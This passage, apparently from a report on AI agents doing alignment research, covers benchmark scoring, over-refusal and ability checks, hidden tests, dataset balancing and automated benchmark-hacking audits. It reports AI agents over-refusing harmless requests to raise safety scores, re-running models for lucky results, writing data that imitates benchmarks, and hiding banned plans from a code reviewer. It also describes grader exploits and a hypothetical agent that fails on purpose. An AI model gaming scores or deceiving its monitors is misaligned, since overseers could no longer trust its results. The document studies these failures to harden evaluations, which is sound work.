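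Chen and colleagues combined many such defences in their August 2026 study. For each of ten alignment failures, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel on one small open model, with two to seven billion parameters. The last column of the table gives the best method's score on the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve:

| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | Hidden test | Gap closed |
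|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | Choices in text adventures | 96% |
| Deception | Saying something it knows is false when pressured | New reasons to deceive | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | Tasks that use tools | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with disguised harmful requests | An unseen kind of disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Writing differently about different groups | Scenes with two people | 60% |
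| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | Cases under EU data law | 57% |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert acts to gain an advantage | Unseen games | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support | Checking summaries | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Sounding confident without knowing | Science questions | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving way to a user's mistaken belief | Pushback over several turns | 26% |

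### Several benchmarks and a geometric mean

For each failure, the agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, or separate parts of benchmarks. The jailbreak tests, for example, disguise harmful requests by adding a string of characters at the end, framing them as role-play, or rewording them. A model that learned to spot only one disguise would still fail on the other two.

Because the score is a geometric mean, a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores 0 instead of the 0.6 an arithmetic mean would give.

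To test whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues gave one team a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the study's hidden benchmark. On two other benchmarks from the full study, it closed 2.0% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%. A designer who had only the one public benchmark and the hidden one would have mistaken the method for a general fix.

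Extra benchmarks take human time as well as computing time. For each candidate benchmark, someone read about 25 items and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that it elicited the intended behaviour.

The geometric mean also makes luck more valuable. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and leaves the third unchanged, at 100 correct answers out of 200. One more correct answer closes 1% of that benchmark's gap and raises the overall score from 0 to 0.19, so the agent has a strong reason to run the same method again.

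Several benchmarks don't help against a trivial strategy that raises all of them, such as refusing everything when every benchmark contains only harmful requests.

### Refusal and other ways to look harmless

Agents did find that refusing more raised their scores. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had three teams of eight agents make a model resist jailbreaks, each team with a single benchmark. A separate check rejected models that refused too many harmless requests. On two of the benchmarks, the rejected methods closed far more of the gap than the accepted ones:

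| Benchmark | Accepted methods | Rejected methods |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 28.6% | 80.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 43.1% | 95.2% |

One rejected model answered only 6% of the harmless requests, when the check required 58%.

It is unclear how many of the main runs this check protected. The rules for those runs list only three tests of general ability, and the paper describes the over-refusal check as an addition for later runs on larger models. But the paper also calls the check "unchanged" in the jailbreak experiment, so some of the main runs may have had it.

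In the later runs, twelve agents spent a week on each of two models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Petri, an automated audit, scored ten safety problems together. On the smaller model, 73 of 340 submissions failed a check, 69 of them for over-refusal. The highest-scoring submission, at 48.0 out of 100, was among those 69, and the best accepted submission scored 21.6.

Even the accepted winner over-refused slightly more than the untrained model, with an average score of 1.047 versus 1.011 on a scale from 1 to 10. The check rejected a model only if the increase was clearly larger than sampling error, and the winner was exactly at that limit. A check like this allows a small amount of damage, and a long search is likely to produce a model with about that much.

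A model that produces babble also looks harmless, because Petri's judge finds nothing to object to. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected models that too often gave only very short or repetitive replies. They also rejected models that had become better at recognizing tests or clearly worse on any of the ten problems. A model might still pass all of these checks if it gave vague replies that neither refuse nor help, but only on sensitive topics.

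With ten problems, a plain geometric mean would often be zero, because the untrained models already did well on most of them and had little room to improve. The later runs used a different formula, where k is the number of problems on which the model improved:

score = (k / 10) × geometric mean of the k shares closed

This again lets an agent earn some score while ignoring a difficult problem. A method that closes half the gap on nine problems and none on the tenth scores 0.45 instead of 0. The formula can also penalise progress, which gives an agent a reason to leave the tenth problem alone. If the same method closes 1% of the tenth gap, that 1% enters the geometric mean and the score falls to 0.34.

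### A check on general ability

Training can also make a model safer by making it less capable. In the main runs, every trained model was therefore tested on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. A model was rejected if its 95% confidence interval on any of the three was entirely below the original model's.

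This rule misses large losses. If a model follows the instructions in 70% of 200 prompts, the interval extends about 6 points on either side, so two such intervals stop overlapping only after a drop of about 13 points. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points, and say that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

The best methods lowered the IFEval score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The best method against reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if training had no effect and the results were independent, all ten IFEval scores would fall in only about one in a thousand studies. The results are not fully independent, since some runs started from the same model, but a real loss is still much more likely than chance.

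One agent's write-up on deception suggests that the cause may be training a model to ignore misleading text at the end of a prompt, which may teach it to ignore all text there, including legitimate instructions. This is a very simple way to resist pressure, and the check allows some of it.

Under the same rule, detecting a drop of 3 points would take about 3,600 prompts per model. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt takes fewer prompts. Suppose that on the same 200 prompts, training makes a model fail 26 that it used to pass and pass 6 that it used to fail. The score drops by 10 points, which the existing rule would accept. But if training had no real effect, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries, so the designer could detect the loss.

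Honest work can also earn nothing under strict scoring. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea and covered seven of the failures. On three of those seven, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven, but the comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while each of the agents' winning scores was the best of about 150 noisy results.

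### Hidden benchmarks

Chen and colleagues required each hidden benchmark to test the same cause of failure in a different setting. The cause had to stay the same because a fix for a model that lies under pressure may not help a model that lies because someone told it to. The agents' software had no permission to read the hidden data, which belonged to a separate user account.

For all ten failures, the method with the highest public score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Nobody had used the hidden scores to choose these methods, so this is the study's best evidence that the gains were not just quirks of the public benchmarks. The methods the researchers later picked with the hidden scores also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and improved Petri's ratings in almost every comparison.

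The public score was a less reliable guide to small differences. On deception, where a higher Petri rating means worse behaviour, the untrained model was rated 7.5. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered this to 5.4, while the winner lowered it to 5.7. A method near the bottom, with a score just above zero, raised it to 8.1. Prompt injection also showed little further gain for methods above the middle of the leaderboard, but the pattern is tentative because Chen and colleagues tested only four methods on each of the two failures.

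Good hidden benchmarks are hard to build because each needs a separate source, and few sources exist for some failures. The hidden test for power seeking used different games from the same collection, and the one for privacy used a different regulation from the same benchmark. An accidental pattern in how someone built the collection could appear in both the hidden part and the rest, as the shortcuts in the weak-to-strong experiment did.

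### Written methods, code review and the cheating that remained

The system froze each agent's short paper before training began, so the agent could not invent a new rationale once it knew the result. One monitor checked the code for benchmark data and copied outputs. Another rejected the method if the code differed from the paper or the paper left out an important detail. Any later change to the code needed new approval.

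After the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 screened the agents' full records for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. They found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent re-ran the same model in the hope of a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10 cases, the agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group.

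Only the re-runs succeeded. One reached the top three of its leaderboard, but the study reported none of them as methods. Code review is poorly suited to stopping re-runs because their code breaks no rules. It would also miss a shortcut the agent had not noticed, such as an accidental pattern in an ordinary public dataset.

The 2.4% is a share of methods, not of agents. Five agents worked on each of ten failures, so the 39 cases average about four for every five agents, though a few agents may account for most of them. The monitors may also have missed some cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

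### The case for balancing data, and its limits

Balancing is meant to remove a shortcut from the data before any agent can find it. In the earlier invented coding data, model A wrote 80 correct and 20 incorrect programs, and model B the reverse. A designer could discard programs until each model had 20 correct and 20 incorrect ones. The authorship rule's accuracy would then fall from 80% to 50%, but only 80 of the 200 programs would remain.

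In *Competency Problems*, from 2021, Gardner and colleagues made the case for removing simple correlations in general. They argued that in a task that requires real understanding of language, no single word should reveal anything about the label. With two labels, this means

P(positive | word) = 0.5 for every word

For instance, the word "excellent" should not settle whether a review is positive, because the review might say "far from excellent". They proposed a statistical test to find words that break this rule, and studied repairing the data with small edits that change an item's label.

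Schwartz and Stanovsky answered in 2022, in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, that nobody can complete this work and that completing it would be a mistake. A tiny dataset shows the difficulty:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| Good | Positive |
| Not good | Negative |
| Bad | Negative |
| Not bad | Positive |

Suppose a sentiment dataset labels "good" and "not bad" positive, and "bad" and "not good" negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, but pairs of words still do. The model should learn these pairs, and balancing them too would mean labelling "not good" positive half the time. In other datasets, a pair may predict the label only because of how people happened to write the items. A procedure that balances every combination removes both kinds of pattern, and eventually everything a model could learn.

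Schwartz and Stanovsky also argued that some correlations are worth keeping, because people use background knowledge to fill in what a text leaves out. They preferred giving models more context, letting them abstain, and relying less on training with large datasets.

Balancing has no natural end. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so a test with 4,000 items has fewer than four items per combination on average. But the designer of a research task doesn't have to balance every combination. Balancing the author, length, difficulty and source of each item, one at a time and in pairs, removes many of the shortcuts that an agent would find first. The designer can then use a partial-input classifier to measure how much shortcuts still help.

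The agents in the August study used the same idea in their training data. About 55% of their methods included matched pairs of examples that differed in only one respect. In the winning method against deception, that difference was whether a planted statement was true, so a model that contradicted everything would get half of the examples wrong.

### When the balance is itself a clue

Balancing a test set can create a new shortcut, because an agent that knows about the even split can force its predictions to match it. Li and colleagues list this hack but do not say how much it improves scores.

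Knowing how many programs are correct can let an agent raise a classifier's accuracy substantially. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 programs are correct and the classifier labels 700 as correct, 480 of them rightly. Its accuracy is 76%. An agent that knows the split can instead label only the 500 highest-rated programs as correct. If 410 of these are correct, accuracy rises to 82%, although the classifier is no better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

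Balancing correct and incorrect programs more finely gives the agent more information. If every problem has exactly one of each, the agent can compare the two and pick the one the classifier rates higher. If the ratings follow normal distributions with equal spread, a classifier that is right 69% of the time on single programs would be right 76% of the time on pairs.

A designer can reduce this problem by varying the share of correct programs at random and keeping it secret. Scoring with AUROC also helps, because it depends only on how the classifier ranks the programs, so moving the cutoff does not change the score. AUROC scoring does not stop an agent from using the pairs, since comparing two programs can change their ranks.

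### Attacking a task before release

Designers often miss shortcuts in their own tasks, so some ask other people or agents to look for them. For AUTOLAB, Xu and colleagues had at least two outside experts review each task. The reviewers asked whether a higher score required a better program, whether the reference solution reached its target, whether an agent could fool the scoring, and whether repeated runs gave similar scores. Consistent scores also limit what an agent can gain by resubmitting.

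The AUTOLAB team had an agent search for shortcuts, and repaired or removed any task that the agent could pass without a real improvement. The team still reads the records of later runs and repairs the scoring when a new exploit appears. Expert review is expensive, though, and AUTOLAB has only 36 tasks.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated such audits with a tool called BenchJack. It directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark computes its scores, search for eight kinds of flaw, and build an exploit that works under the benchmark's normal rules. Common flaws include letting the agent being tested alter the environment where the grader runs, and leaving answers where that agent can access them.

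BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Wang and colleagues then alternated attacks and repairs on four of the benchmarks. This cut the share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit from nearly 100% to under 10%, and after three rounds two of the four had no exploitable tasks left. All four had sound basic designs, so the result may not apply to benchmarks that need rebuilding.

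*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* reports that three leading models found exploits for 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) without seeing the grading code. To repair such tasks, one agent looks for an exploit, a second changes the grader to block it, and a third tries to solve the task honestly. If the honest attempt fails, the system undoes the change.

The loop ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and stronger models then attacked the repaired tasks:

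| Attack | KernelBench, before and after | Terminal Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, told of known exploits | 62%, 0% | 50%, 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 76%, 0% | 39%, 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no hints | 61%, 0% | |

The loop probably did better on KernelBench because all its tasks share one grader, so a fix found on one task protects the others. Many exploits on Terminal Bench are task-specific.

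Repairs can also block honest solutions. To save computation on KernelBench, the researchers replaced the agent that solves tasks honestly with a single reference solution. One repair then blocked a legitimate way of compiling code, and the check did not detect this because the reference solution did not compile code that way.

Changing the grader cannot remove a shortcut that produces correct answers. On the mathematics testbed of the weak-to-strong experiment, counting answers produced mostly correct labels, and a grader that rejected them would also reject the same labels from an honest method. The designer could instead require agents to submit code rather than predictions, run each method once with the teacher's real labels and once with shuffled ones, and give credit only for the difference in score. Counting answers would then earn nothing, because it would score the same in both runs.

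Running each method a second time with random labels in place of the teacher's, and crediting only the difference in score, would double the computation required. It would also give no credit to unsupervised elicitation, a legitimate method that ignores the teacher. An agent could still cheat by writing code that checks whether the labels look random and fails on purpose if they do. Someone would have to read the code to catch that.
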